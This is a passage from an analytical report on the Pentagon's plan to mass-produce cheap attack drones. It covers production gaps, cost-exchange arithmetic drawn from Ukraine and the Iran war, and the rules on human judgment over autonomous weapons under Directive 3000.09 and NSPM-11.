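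Companies also need enough factory space and workers. Ukraine is helping with designs and experience. All six Ukrainian companies invited to Gauntlet 2 had formed joint ventures with American manufacturers or were moving towards it. General Cherry, for example, works with Wilcox Industries in New Hampshire. These partnerships can transfer a tested design quickly, but they do not give American manufacturers the access to Chinese parts that Ukraine has.

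The drones would need a modest amount of explosive by the standards of artillery production. If each drone carried two kilograms, a million would need 2,000 tonnes. That would fill about 185,000 standard American 155-millimetre shells, which hold almost 11 kilograms each, or less than two months' output at the Army's goal of 100,000 a month. However, the United States stopped making TNT in the 1980s, and the Army ordered a new plant in Kentucky only in 2024. Each drone also needs a fuze that works reliably and does not go off while a soldier is carrying the drone.

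The services will have to use or store the drones once they arrive. In December 2025, Ukrainska Pravda's *Around 60% of frontline strikes carried out by drones* (2025) cited an estimate that Russia and Ukraine were each using 4,000 to 5,000 FPVs a day. At that rate, a million would last one side about seven months. American troops would use far fewer in peacetime. If 20,000 pilots each destroyed ten a year in training, they would use 200,000 of the million in a year, and the other 800,000 would go into storage.

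Drones do not keep well in storage. Batteries lose capacity, and because they can catch fire, warehouses must store them a safe distance from warheads. Their radios may also be useless against the next enemy's jammers. The Pentagon could limit the waste by stockpiling motors and airframes, which age slowly, and fitting radios and batteries shortly before use. It could also pay factories to keep spare capacity, though Congress might struggle to defend spending on idle machines.

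The services need to train pilots before they can use a million drones. Two hours of instruction is enough to fly a drone in a competition, but hitting a moving vehicle through jamming takes more training. A unit that trains with only a few drones a month will not be ready to use thousands, so the first large deliveries would probably be more useful for training than in storage.

### Ukraine, Russia and China

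Metz estimates that Ukraine will make between six and seven million FPVs in 2026, or about 500,000 a month. In July, President Volodymyr Zelensky said Ukraine produces 10 million drones a year and gave a target of 20 million, according to *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year* (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026). His figure covers drones in general, not just the small attack drones Metz counts, so the two figures do not necessarily conflict.

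Ukrainian figures also mix capacity, output and deliveries. In January the country's security council put the industry's capacity at more than 8 million FPVs a year, in National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Results of Ukraine’s Defense Industry in 2025* (2026). Ukraine's forces expected to receive 3 million in 2025, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine on track to receive total of 3 million FPV drones* (2025). Deliveries of all drones through the defence ministry's buying agency have since grown to almost 3.7 times those of the same period in 2025, as reported by Powers (2026), in *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry*. (That is a rise of about 270 per cent, and the figure measures one agency's deliveries rather than national production.)

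Ukraine's rapid growth in drone production is encouraging for the Pentagon. It made 800,000 drones in 2023, 2.2 million in 2024 and at least 4 million in 2025, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026*. Metz argues that the first 200,000 drones are the hardest for the United States too, because expanding an industry is easier than starting one. But Ukraine was fighting for survival, could buy Chinese parts and had a customer for every working drone.

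The Polish think tank OSW (2025) estimated that a Ukrainian brigade uses several hundred FPV drones a month but needs about 2,500. At 2,500 a month, the Pentagon's entire first order of 30,000 would supply one brigade for a year.

The gap is also wide for long-range drones. Ukraine makes about 300 a day and wants to make 1,000, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia* (2026). Ukraine would match the year's delivery of one-way attack drones to Central Command in under five days.

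Russia's current output is harder to establish. In December 2025, Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, said Russia aimed to make 500,000 FPVs a month, but this is an opponent's account of a target. China publishes no count of its military attack drones, but it holds almost 90 per cent of the world drone market, according to Warrior Maven's report on a Senate hearing. Its factories already supply parts to both sides in Ukraine and could probably make enormous numbers of small attack drones.

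In late 2025, RFE/RL cited a New York Times estimate that the United States made fewer than 100,000 drones a year.

### The rate a million drones would need

A million drones a year is about 83,000 a month. Drone Dominance received 13,440 from early March to 25 August, an average of roughly 2,400 a month. Monthly deliveries would have to increase about 34-fold for the United States to reach a million a year.

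The summer's figures were better. By June the Pentagon had accepted a first batch and shipped nearly 2,000 more drones, so at most about 11,500 of the August total arrived over the next ten weeks or so. That is around 5,000 a month, the highest rate the programme's published figures support. Reaching a million a year would require about 17 times that rate. The count excludes drones that the services bought separately, such as the Marines' 8,000, but including them would leave a gap of similar size.

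If the last competition leads to an order for 150,000 drones and companies deliver them all within six months, the rate will reach 25,000 a month, or 300,000 a year. Production would then have to more than triple again to reach the first million.

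## The economics of cheap, expendable drones

Hegseth's plan to buy drones by the million assumes that the military will lose most of them. Supporters call this approach "affordable attrition" or "affordable mass". Under it, an attacker accepts heavy losses of cheap weapons to exhaust a defender who must spend more on each shot. Russia has fought Ukraine this way since 2022, and Iran tried it against the United States and its Gulf partners in 2026.

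### From bombers to "affordable mass"

*From Slogan to Standard* (Benitez, 2026) argues that a force has affordable mass only if it can replace its losses as fast as it is likely to take them. In 1944, for example, the US Army Air Forces were losing 100 to 250 heavy bombers a month but could keep attacking because a single plant was building about 650 a month. A $1,000 drone fails this test if troops use 20,000 a month and factories make 5,000. Benitez discloses that he runs a company that develops low-cost drones, but his standard is harder for such companies to meet than a simple price limit.

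Hamilton and Ochmanek (2020) applied the idea to drones in *Operating Low-Cost, Reusable Unmanned Aerial Vehicles in Contested Environments*, a report for the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that does much of its work for the Pentagon. They proposed a network of cheap aircraft that the United States would replace faster than an enemy could shoot them down, until the enemy ran out of interceptor missiles. The plan depended on keeping the cost of the aircraft, "including launch", low enough. According to RAND's *Can Cheap Drones Be the Answer to Tensions in the Taiwan Strait?* (2023), an Air Force strategist later worked with RAND on simulations that used such drones to watch for an invasion fleet in the strait.

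Benitez writes that the phrase "affordable mass" entered public debate in 2021 as an idea about munitions, and that the Air Force adopted it in 2023 for aircraft that would accompany its fighters. In *First Ukraine, Now Iran*, Horowitz and Kahn prefer "precise mass", to stress that the new weapons are accurate as well as cheap.

### Two formulas and a worked example

The attacker's basic measure is the average cost of destroying one target:

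**cost per target destroyed = unit cost ÷ (chance of arriving × chance of destroying the target on arrival)**

If a $10,000 drone reaches its target half the time and destroys it half the time it arrives, the attacker needs an average of four drones, or $40,000, to destroy one target.

The cost exchange also includes the defender:

**cost exchange = (defender's spending on interceptors + damage) ÷ attacker's spending**

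A result above 1 means that the defender loses more money than the attacker spends.

CSIS's *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia's Drone Strikes* provides prices for the first formula. It puts Russia's Shahed-type drones at $35,000 each and finds that about 10 per cent reached their targets up to the end of 2024, which gives $350,000 per target struck. Russia's most cost-effective missile was probably the Kh-22, an air-launched cruise missile that arrived about 95 per cent of the time and cost around $1 million per target struck. CSIS had no data on how often an arriving weapon destroyed its target, so the comparison treats every arrival as a success.

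On these figures, getting a drone to the target costs about a third as much as getting a missile there. The drone loses that advantage if fewer than 3.5 per cent of drones arrive, and it can also lose it against a tough target. With invented odds of destroying a reinforced building of one in five for an arriving drone and four in five for an arriving missile, each building destroyed costs $1.75 million with drones and $1.25 million with missiles.

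The price of the drone is uncertain too. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian government-backed outlet, reports, citing leaked documents, that Russia at first paid Iran between $193,000 and $370,000 per drone, depending on the size of the order. Ukrainian military intelligence later put the cost of Russian-made versions at about $70,000. If 10 per cent of drones arrive, a $70,000 drone still costs less per target than the missile, but a $193,000 drone costs almost twice as much.

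Suppose an attacker launches 100 drones at $35,000 each, or $3.5 million in total. The defender uses one interceptor for each drone it stops, and each drone that gets through does $500,000 of damage (an invented figure). Horowitz and Kahn put a Patriot missile at about $4 million and a Coyote, a small American interceptor, at $125,000. Mukhina (2026), in *Ukraine's top war charity names only way to save*, puts the lowest cost of stopping a drone at $2,000, using an interceptor drone. The table shows the cost exchange for each interceptor.

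| Interceptor | 5% of drones arrive | 10% arrive | 20% arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot, $4 million | 109 | 104 | 94 |
| Coyote, $125,000 | 4.1 | 4.6 | 5.7 |
| Interceptor drone, $2,000 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 2.9 |

A defender using Coyote interceptors loses more money than the attacker even if it stops every drone, because each shot costs more than three times as much as its target. A defender using $2,000 interceptor drones loses less than the attacker if fewer than about 7 per cent of the attacking drones get through. Nearly all of that defender's losses come from damage, so stopping a few more drones saves it more than using an even cheaper interceptor.

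The Patriot figures are optimistic for the defender because they assume one missile per target. The Oman Observer's *How Iran’s low-tech drones have cost the US* says that standard practice is to fire at least two, which would roughly double the figures.

But the ratio is a poor guide to whether the defender should shoot. A commander whose barracks is about to be hit has to weigh the missile's price against the lives and property it would save, whatever the drone cost. JINSA, a Washington group that favours close military ties with Israel, estimated that interceptors prevented $15 billion of property damage in the June 2025 war between Israel and Iran, and saved Israel more than $13 billion after subtracting the cost of the interceptors. The estimate depends on assumptions about what the Iranian weapons would have hit.

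### What the counts from Ukraine show

Most public figures on arrival rates come from Ukraine's air force, which reports how many drones Russia launched and how many Ukraine stopped. CSIS used a collection of the air force's social media posts covering more than 14,700 drones. Ukraine has an interest in reporting success and in keeping Russia from learning about damage, and outsiders have no Russian launch records to check the figures against.

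*December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* (Anokhin, 2026) counted 54,538 launches in 2025 and 7,263 hits, or about 13 per cent. The monthly hit rate rose from under 3 per cent in February to almost 19 per cent in October. CSIS's *Russia's Massed Strikes* attributes the rise to better tactics, such as staggered waves, overlapping routes and higher altitudes, rather than failing defences.

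These percentages understate how often armed drones get through, because many of the drones are decoys. About 60 per cent of those launched in the last quarter of 2025 were strike drones. If strike drones accounted for all of December's 886 hits, 29 per cent of them got through, compared with 17 per cent of all drones. Anokhin's table also classes every drone as either a hit or an interception and does not record what the hits destroyed, so it does not provide the second probability in the cost formula.

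Analysts disagree about whether bigger drone attacks work better. The Marine Corps Association's *Exquisite and Insufficient* argues that the Shahed becomes more effective as more are launched. Anokhin found the lowest hit rates in the largest attacks. On the night of 26 December 2025, only 25 of 519 drones got through, whereas 40 to 50 per cent sometimes got through in attacks with 100 to 200 drones. The largest attacks contain more decoys and often fly deeper into Ukraine, so their low hit rate doesn't prove that size is a disadvantage. They also accompany missiles, and Anokhin thinks it is more important for the drones to wear down the defences for those missiles than to hit targets themselves.

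Ukraine expanded its force of interceptor drones in 2026, and by May they had destroyed more than 3,500 Russian drones, according to *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026). In June Ukraine stopped 92 per cent of 5,749 Russian drones, according to a count by the Ukrainian analytical group Informational Resistance, reported in *Russia's drone barrages slowed in June. Its bombers are worn out* (Euromaidan Press). Russia then switched much of its effort to jet-powered versions, which are too fast for most of the cheap interceptors. It launched about 350 of these in June and 1,500 in July.

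In September Ukraine stopped only about 55 per cent of Russia's jet-powered drones. By 6 December its commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, said it was stopping 80 per cent of them and 95 to 100 per cent of propeller drones, according to Fenbert (2026), in *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*. The general staff's figures for a week in late November were slightly lower, at 77 and 91 per cent. That week 255 jet-powered drones and about 70 others got through, according to Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week*.

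*Ukrainian Armed Forces OWA UAV attacks in Russia* (Owl Insight, 2026) reports that Ukraine stopped 82 per cent of the 6,421 Russian drones counted in November.

| Period | Drones launched | Share not stopped | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2022 to December 2024 | More than 14,700 | About 10% | CSIS |
| 2025 | 54,538 | 13% | Anokhin |
| June 2026 | 5,749 | 8% | Informational Resistance |
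| November 2026 | 6,421 | 18% | Owl Insight |

The jets behind this recovery cost several times as much as the older drones, according to Meduza's *Putin claims that Ukraine has no ‘antidote’ to Russia’s new jet-powered drones* (2026). If a propeller drone costs $35,000 and a jet costs four times as much, or $140,000, Russia spends $700,000 per arrival whether it sends propeller drones with a 5 per cent chance of arriving or jets with a 20 per cent chance. The jets also force Ukraine to use more expensive defences. F-16 fighters shoot down 40 per cent of the jets, and Drapatyi said the fighters' missiles were in short supply.

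Neither formula includes deaths. In October 2026, 95 per cent more civilians were killed in Ukraine than a year earlier, according to United Nations figures that Fenbert cites. Russian missiles and drones both contributed to the increase.

There is less evidence on Ukraine's long-range drones. Russia's defence ministry said it destroyed 15,848 of them in November, but it publishes no figure for those that got through. Defence Blog's *Cheap drones are beating Russia’s billion-dollar air defenses* suggests that Ukraine may have made 1,800 to 2,700 successful strikes in May, assuming that 20 to 30 per cent of 8,973 drones hit their targets. But 8,973 is the number Russia claimed to have intercepted, so the estimate counts drones reported as shot down as successful strikes.

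### Drones and interceptors in the Iran war

The United States first used its own Shahed-type drone, LUCAS, on 28 February 2026. Central Command launched it together with Tomahawk cruise missiles, according to Small Wars Journal's *Shahed vs Clone* (2026). Military Times (2026) reported that the official announcement listed the kinds of target in the whole operation, including command posts, air defences and airfields. The list does not separate the drones' targets from those of other weapons, so it cannot be used to calculate LUCAS's cost per target. CSIS's *Iran War Cost Estimate Update* noted that only a limited number of LUCAS drones were available.

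Iran used far more drones. By 8 March the defence ministry of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) had detected 1,422 Iranian drones and intercepted 1,342 of them, or 94 per cent, according to Breaking Defense (2026). At $35,000 each, the drones would have cost Iran about $50 million, or $620,000 for each of the 80 that the UAE did not intercept. Iran was mainly trying to disrupt infrastructure and use up interceptors, according to CSIS's *Unpacking Iran's Drone Campaign in the Gulf*, so damage alone does not fully measure what it got for the money.

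The UAE's interception rate fell to roughly 88 per cent on 9 and 10 March, and the ministry stopped publishing rates after 11 March, according to NDTV's *The Curious Reason Iran Eased Down Its 'Drone Swarms' After March 9*. Iran was sending fewer drones by then, perhaps in small groups that are harder to detect, and the defences may also have been wearing down. Janes reported that the ministry later gave a total of 1,977 drones "engaged" by 31 March, which does not necessarily mean that all of them were shot down.

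A few successful drones did serious harm. One attack killed six American service members, and Iranian strikes destroyed US radars, Horowitz and Kahn report.

The fighting also used up a large share of the defenders' missiles. Fox News reported a JINSA estimate that Bahrain had fired up to 87 per cent of its Patriots, the UAE and Kuwait about 75 per cent and Qatar about 40 per cent. Park's *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories* put American stocks, after fighting resumed in the summer, at fewer than 1,000 Patriots and about 250 THAAD interceptors, which stop ballistic missiles at high altitude. Patriots take a long time to replace, and Lockheed Martin made only about 600 in 2025.

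These losses do not prove the common claim that cheap drones exhaust expensive defences. THAAD is not a weapon against drones, and the United States and its partners also needed Patriots to stop Iran's ballistic missiles, 433 of which the UAE alone had engaged by 31 March. None of these estimates shows how many Patriots were fired at drones. Iran's attacks did not stop the bombing, and Park judged that they had not reduced American and allied operations. They did drain the stocks, which could weaken the United States in a war with China.

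### Jamming and cheap interceptors

In early 2026 a Ukrainian air force official said that jamming and false navigation signals neutralised nearly half of Russia's drones on some nights, according to CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran*. Jamming can send a drone off course without the defender firing a shot, and it can remove the attacker's cost advantage. Ukraine's interception rate rose from 77 per cent in February 2024 to 97 per cent in May, apparently because of a flaw in a Russian navigation antenna. When only 3 per cent of drones arrive, an attacker using $35,000 drones spends almost $1.2 million per target struck, which is more than the cost of the missile in the worked example.

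Russia recovered by redesigning the antenna and increasing its elements from four to 16 in about two years, so that it could resist jamming from more directions at once. New parts can reach combat quickly. Workers had installed one drone's satellite receiver just a week before Ukraine shot the drone down.

Cheap interceptor drones threaten the idea more directly, because they can make defence cheaper than attack, but their price is only part of the cost. According to Meduza, Ukraine's interceptors rely on a network of radars, cameras and microphones that pick up approaching engines. Software then steers the interceptor in the last seconds. The defender has to station sensors and crews wherever an attack might come, and pay for them even when there is no attack.

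This affects American attack drones as much as American defences. LUCAS is a propeller-driven copy of the kind of drone that Ukraine now says it stops at least 95 per cent of the time. If China built a network like Ukraine's around its ports and airfields, the Pentagon would have to choose, as Russia does, between slow drones that rarely reach their targets and faster ones that cost much more.

### Small warheads and long distances

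A Shahed carries about 110 pounds (50 kilograms) of explosive, and a Kh-22 about 2,200 pounds. On CSIS's figures, Russia spends about $3,200 for each pound of warhead that arrives by drone and about $450 for each pound that arrives by missile. The missile's larger warhead is often unnecessary, because 110 pounds is enough to wreck a parked aircraft, a radar or a fuel tank. But 110 pounds may do nothing to a deep bunker, and ten explosions of that size on the roof don't do the same damage as one large explosion inside.

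Russia has since fitted some drones with warheads of 200 pounds or more. LUCAS probably started with a smaller warhead. SpektreWorks based it on a target drone that carries 40 pounds and flies about 500 miles, according to a Military Times article quoted in Isegoria's *US confirms first combat use of LUCAS one-way attack drone* (2026).

That range is enough in the Persian Gulf but a serious limitation in the Pacific. Taiwan is about 400 miles from the main American bases on Okinawa and 1,700 miles from Guam. US forces would have to launch these drones from islands or ships well within reach of Chinese missiles, or buy larger drones that carry more fuel and cost more.

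Slow drones also have difficulty hitting moving ships. An early Russian Shahed flies at up to 180 kilometres an hour, so a 500-mile flight takes about four and a half hours. A warship at 20 knots can travel about 100 miles in that time. The drone would need to receive updates on the ship's position during the flight or search for the ship itself, which requires better sensors and radio links and raises the price. Russia has partly solved this by using its drones as radio relays for one another, but that works only when enough of them are in the air.

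### The cost of launching them

Hamilton and Ochmanek's phrase "including launch" matters because a drone's price usually leaves out the truck or catapult, the crew, the transport to the battlefield and the intelligence that locates the target. If those add $20,000 per drone, a figure chosen for illustration, the cost of launching a $35,000 drone rises to $55,000. If one in ten drones arrives, the cost per target struck rises from $350,000 to $550,000, because the drones that fail need crews and transport too.

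Unreliable drones have the same effect. Benitez points out that a $200,000 weapon that is half as reliable as its competitor effectively costs $400,000, and troops have to move and store twice as many.

### An enemy with larger factories

Attrition favours the side that can replace its losses for longer. In a war against China, the dominant maker of small drones and their parts, that side may not be the United States. Even Russia, with a much smaller economy, planned to build up to 1,000 Shahed-type drones a day in 2026, according to Horowitz and Kahn.

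A favorable cost ratio does not solve this problem. Suppose each attack costs the United States $1 million and China $3 million. If China can spend five times as much in total, it will still have money left when the United States runs out.

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, ran a tabletop exercise on a war over Taiwan, in which participants talked through each side's moves. In the exercise, American forces on a Japanese island and in the Philippines struggled to withstand repeated Chinese drone attacks, according to C-UAS Hub. The result reflects the participants' judgement and the scenario's assumptions, not measured drone arrival rates.

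Osburg, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful, arguing in *Realizing the Promise of the Drone Revolution* that large numbers of cheap, adaptable drones could help the United States deter or defeat a major power with larger forces. A defender does not have to match everything the attacker builds. If China tried to invade Taiwan, for example, the United States and Taiwan could concentrate on sinking transport ships, which take much longer to replace than drones. That strategy depends on drones that can find and cripple a ship at sea.

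### Drones alongside missiles and artillery

Many supporters of cheap drones, including Hegseth, want them in addition to missiles and artillery. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Buy Our Way Out* notes that both armies in Ukraine were still firing hundreds of thousands of artillery rounds in 2025, despite their millions of drones. Shells arrive within a minute or two, and neither fog nor most jamming stops them.

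Missiles can also do things that drones still cannot. Ukraine intercepted only 8 per cent of Russia's ballistic missiles between September and November 2026, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine intercepted only 8% of Russian ballistic missiles in recent months* (2026). A commander who has to hit a particular headquarters before its staff leave will pay more for a missile's speed and certainty.

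Horowitz and Kahn reply that drones are already replacing artillery, cruise missiles and surveillance aircraft in some roles. Benitez objects to using $1.5 million stealth missiles on targets that a cheaper weapon could destroy. According to a National Defense University (2025) study, armed forces need both cheap and expensive weapons, but the Pentagon has a persistent bias towards small numbers of expensive ones. On this view, the need for both can become an excuse to keep buying mostly expensive weapons.

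Keating's *Mass Drones to Save Missiles* proposes using large numbers of long-range drones in the Pacific to conserve the limited supply of missiles. The figures from the worked example show how combining the two could save money. Suppose a force has to strike 100 fuel tanks, which any arriving weapon destroys, and 20 of the reinforced buildings. Using only missiles would cost $125 million and using only drones $70 million, while using drones on the tanks and missiles on the buildings would cost $60 million. If jamming cut the drones' arrival rate to 3 per cent, as Ukraine apparently managed in May 2024, missiles would be cheaper for all 120 targets.

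## What the weapons decide and what people must decide

A drone can stay useful under jamming if its software does more of the pilot's work. The Pentagon's main rules on how much the software may do are in Directive 3000.09. The directive requires the military to design weapons so that people can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and some autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials. It does not ban particular weapons, as the legal site Lawfare points out, although many people inside and outside the department believe it does. President Trump ordered an update in June 2026, but no new version appears to be public.

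### Functions that software can take over

The simplest function is navigation without satellite signals. Software works out the weapon's position by comparing the ground below with stored maps or images, as the Tomahawk cruise missile has done for decades. This keeps a drone on course when satellite signals are jammed, but it does not choose the target.

Software can also follow a target that a person has chosen. A soldier locks a Javelin anti-tank missile onto a vehicle before firing, and the missile then steers itself. Some drones do the same when jamming cuts the pilot's link, but the pilot then can't call off the strike if an ambulance pulls up beside the target.

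Recognition software marks objects in an image as trucks, radars or people. The Pentagon's Maven Smart System does this with drone footage, and people decide what to do with the results, according to a 2026 paper by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group. In March 2026 the Pentagon made Maven a programme of record, CSIS reports.

Machines can also pass targets to one another. Navy ships already combine their radar data, so one ship can fire at a missile that another has detected. Getting a swarm of cheap drones to divide targets among themselves is harder, and the Pentagon is still working on this in projects such as Swarm Forge.

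The last function is choosing a target and attacking it without a person's approval. Some American defences have been able to do this for decades. ARI lists the Navy's Aegis system, the Army's Patriot and the Phalanx gun, which protects ships from missiles. These systems mostly defend against aircraft and missiles in open sky, where there is much less that could be mistaken for a target than on a city street.

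| Function | Fielded US examples | Less mature or unconfirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Navigating without satellites | Cruise missiles | Cheap versions for small drones |
| Following a chosen target | Guided missiles | Dependable tracking by cheap drones |
| Recognising kinds of target | Maven, as an aid to analysts | Recognition on board cheap drones in unfamiliar places |
| Sharing targets within a group | Navy ships | Swarms of cheap drones |
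| Choosing and attacking alone | Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot, for defence | Attack drones |

CSIS judges that nobody has yet fielded a drone that can plan its route, find a target and strike it entirely by itself, and considers Russia's V2U the closest. But later in the same analysis, CSIS inconsistently describes Russia as "already fielding fully autonomous systems". As of March, American officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States was developing lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026).

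### Where the directive draws the line

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the latest public text of the directive, classifies weapons by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to attack only the individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Any weapon that can select and attack targets without further input is autonomous, even if an operator is watching and can stop it.

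A "specific group" means something like a particular formation of enemy tanks, not all tanks of one model. A drone that an operator sends against three tanks beside a certain bridge is working as a semi-autonomous weapon. If the operator instead tells it to attack any tank of that model within ten kilometres, it is working as an autonomous one. The same drone could do both, and a software update could add the second mode.

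The directive doesn't apply to mines, cyber weapons, unarmed drones, or munitions that an operator guides manually, for example by wire. A first-person-view drone that a pilot steers by fibre-optic cable all the way to its target is therefore probably exempt. Many of the small drones the Pentagon is now buying may not come under these rules unless software takes over part of the attack.

Tan (2026) complains in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. Tan wants the Pentagon to update its definitions without starting again.

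### How much judgment is appropriate

The directive does not define "appropriate". A 2018 US government paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service calls it "a flexible term" whose meaning can vary with the weapon and the circumstances. Human judgment means that people make the broader decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but they do not have to control it manually. A commander who sends a drone to hunt for radars in an empty stretch of desert for half an hour may have exercised enough judgment, even if nobody approves each strike.

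Some flexibility makes sense because the same software can be far more dangerous in one place than in another. Suppose, with invented figures, that a drone identifies 95 per cent of military trucks and mistakes 2 per cent of civilian vehicles for military ones. In an area with 100 military trucks and 20 civilian vehicles, it would mark, on average, 95 trucks and less than one civilian vehicle as targets. In a town with 10 military trucks and 1,000 civilian vehicles, it would mark about 10 trucks and 20 civilian vehicles, so about two-thirds of its targets would be civilian.

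A person who checked each target in the town and caught three-quarters of the mistakes would prevent 15 wrongful attacks but still let through five civilian vehicles, a third of the remaining targets. In such a place, the commander's decision not to use the weapon at all may matter more than checking each target.

The standard is flexible, but that also makes it hard to violate. The directive sets no minimum time for a decision and no limit on how many weapons one person may supervise. Two commanders could give their drones very different amounts of autonomy, and both could reasonably claim to comply.

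### The senior review

An autonomous weapon normally needs approval twice. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs must all approve it. Before the weapon reaches troops, the same officials must approve it, except that the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering.

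At the first stage, the officials examine the design and the plans for testing. They must verify, for instance, that the weapon will operate only within the area and time its commander intends, and that the way it selects targets accounts for the risk to people who aren't targets. At the second stage, they need test evidence, trained operators, and a way to notice when changed conditions make the weapon unsafe. Lawyers review the weapon at both stages.

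The review does not apply to:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- supervised weapons that defend occupied bases or crewed vehicles, ships and aircraft against sudden or mass attacks, by striking objects rather than people;
- supervised weapons that defend deployed drones or uncrewed vessels, again by striking only objects;
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against objects.

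An automatic gun that shoots down drones over a barracks under an operator's supervision would therefore be exempt, but it would need the review before it could select enemy soldiers as targets.

The deputy defense secretary can waive the review in cases of "urgent military need" at the request of one of the four officials involved. The directive's separate testing requirements still apply. According to the Congressional Research Service, the fiscal 2026 defense act requires the Pentagon to tell Congress about each waiver.

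Little public information shows how strict the review is in practice. In 2019 a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet needed it. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that the Pentagon declined to discuss the review of any particular weapon. The Pentagon had still disclosed little by June 2026, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). Congress should know more than the public, because a 2024 law requires annual reports through 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons that the Pentagon approves and deploys.

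### Testing, and testing again

The directive requires realistic tests of both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, regardless of how the Pentagon buys them. The testers must assume that the enemy adapts. If a weapon cannot complete an attack within the limits its commander set, it must stop the attack or get more instructions from the operator.

Later changes also need tests to make sure they have not damaged critical safety features. For weapons that use artificial intelligence, the tests must show that engineers can quickly reprogram the software with new data. That requirement fits Hegseth's plan to revise drones in short cycles.

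The rules on repeat reviews fit the plan less well. An approved autonomous weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or "expected adversarial countermeasures" change substantially. The new command is supposed to revise its drones because enemies keep inventing countermeasures. Fitting a sturdier radio would probably not require another review, but retraining a target recogniser to detect new decoys might. The directive sets no deadline for the officials, and if a review took three months while the enemy changed decoys every month, the retrained recogniser could be out of date before it was approved.

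Hegseth wants to test weapons on battlefields. The second approval comes before "fielding", which the directive defines as operational use rather than tests or experiments, so the Pentagon could try to skip that approval by calling a drone's first strikes on a real enemy an experiment. This reading would be strained, since attacking an enemy is operational use by any ordinary meaning, but the directive doesn't address the case.

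The Pentagon's independent test office sets the standards for operational tests. It lost about half its staff in 2025. The administration's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association.

### The orders of 2026

Hegseth's artificial intelligence strategy of January 2026 called for adopting the technology at "wartime speed", as ARI notes. On 9 January he also ordered a new policy requiring companies to accept "any lawful use" of the AI models they sell to the Pentagon, according to the Arms Control Association. Neither step changed Directive 3000.09, which the Congressional Research Service still listed in March as last revised in January 2023.

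Trump ordered the rewrite on 5 June, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). He gave Hegseth 90 days to update the directive and told him to review it every year after that. The deadline was 3 September, about four weeks before Hegseth announced the new command. If Hegseth has changed the directive without publishing it, a 2023 law requires him to notify the defence committees within 30 days and explain why.

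NSPM-11 does not mention the standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment". It requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. "Controllability" here means being able to monitor a system and its results and "take corrective action as needed". That could mean stopping a drone before it strikes, or fixing the next batch after a drone has hit the wrong house. If the new directive relied on controllability alone, it would be weaker than the 2023 text.

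The memorandum also replaces President Biden's 2024 policy on AI in national security. *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (Freedberg, 2026) describes this as a sweeping revision of Biden-era guardrails. The annual review may be partly intended to hurry the Pentagon along, but it is reasonable for a technology that changes this fast. The 2012 version of the directive went more than ten years without a full rewrite.

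A week after the memorandum, Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, warned Hegseth in a letter that a rapid update could put American troops and allies at risk (Gallego, 2026). He asked what the Pentagon would do to limit the danger if it shortened testing, fielded weapons faster or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment.

### Software that directs weapons

CSIS wants the updated directive to adopt its broader definition, which includes software that commands weapons. Otherwise, a review of each drone could miss the software that selected whom to attack.

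Ukraine shows why armies want such programs. CSIS estimates that one strike by a first-person-view drone requires three to six people, including a pilot, an engineer and a commander. Ukraine coordinates its drones with software called Delta, which began in 2016 as a digital map made by volunteers. Delta combines drone video, satellite images and reports from civilians, and helps keep drones from colliding. CSIS expects such software to eventually select targets and order attacks by itself, but does not report that Delta does so now.

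The Pentagon may not need a new definition to cover such a program. Its dictionary defines a "weapon system" as a weapon and the related equipment needed to operate it, which could include software that launches drones. Stating this outright would still be useful, because a company might otherwise sell the drones and the targeting program separately and argue that neither was an autonomous weapon.

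A definition can also be too broad. At one point, CSIS proposes to include any software agent "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction", which might cover a program that schedules fuel deliveries to a bomber base. CSIS's formal definition is better because it still requires a system to select and engage targets. But it would exclude Maven as long as a person approved each target, however quickly.

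### A legal minimum

ARI worries most about people approving targets without really considering them. A hypothetical analyst who had to check 500 targets in an eight-hour shift would have less than a minute for each. People under time pressure tend to trust a machine's recommendation, a habit psychologists call automation bias.

ARI's best evidence comes from the Patriot air-defence system in the 2003 Iraq war. A Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet, and the operator had less than ten seconds to react. The Army then put its launchers on standby so that no missile could be fired unless a person took a deliberate step. In a second accident, an officer ordered the launchers to be ready, apparently without realising that this would start an automatic attack. People had formal control in both cases, but the operator had too little time to react and the officer didn't understand the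 system well enough.

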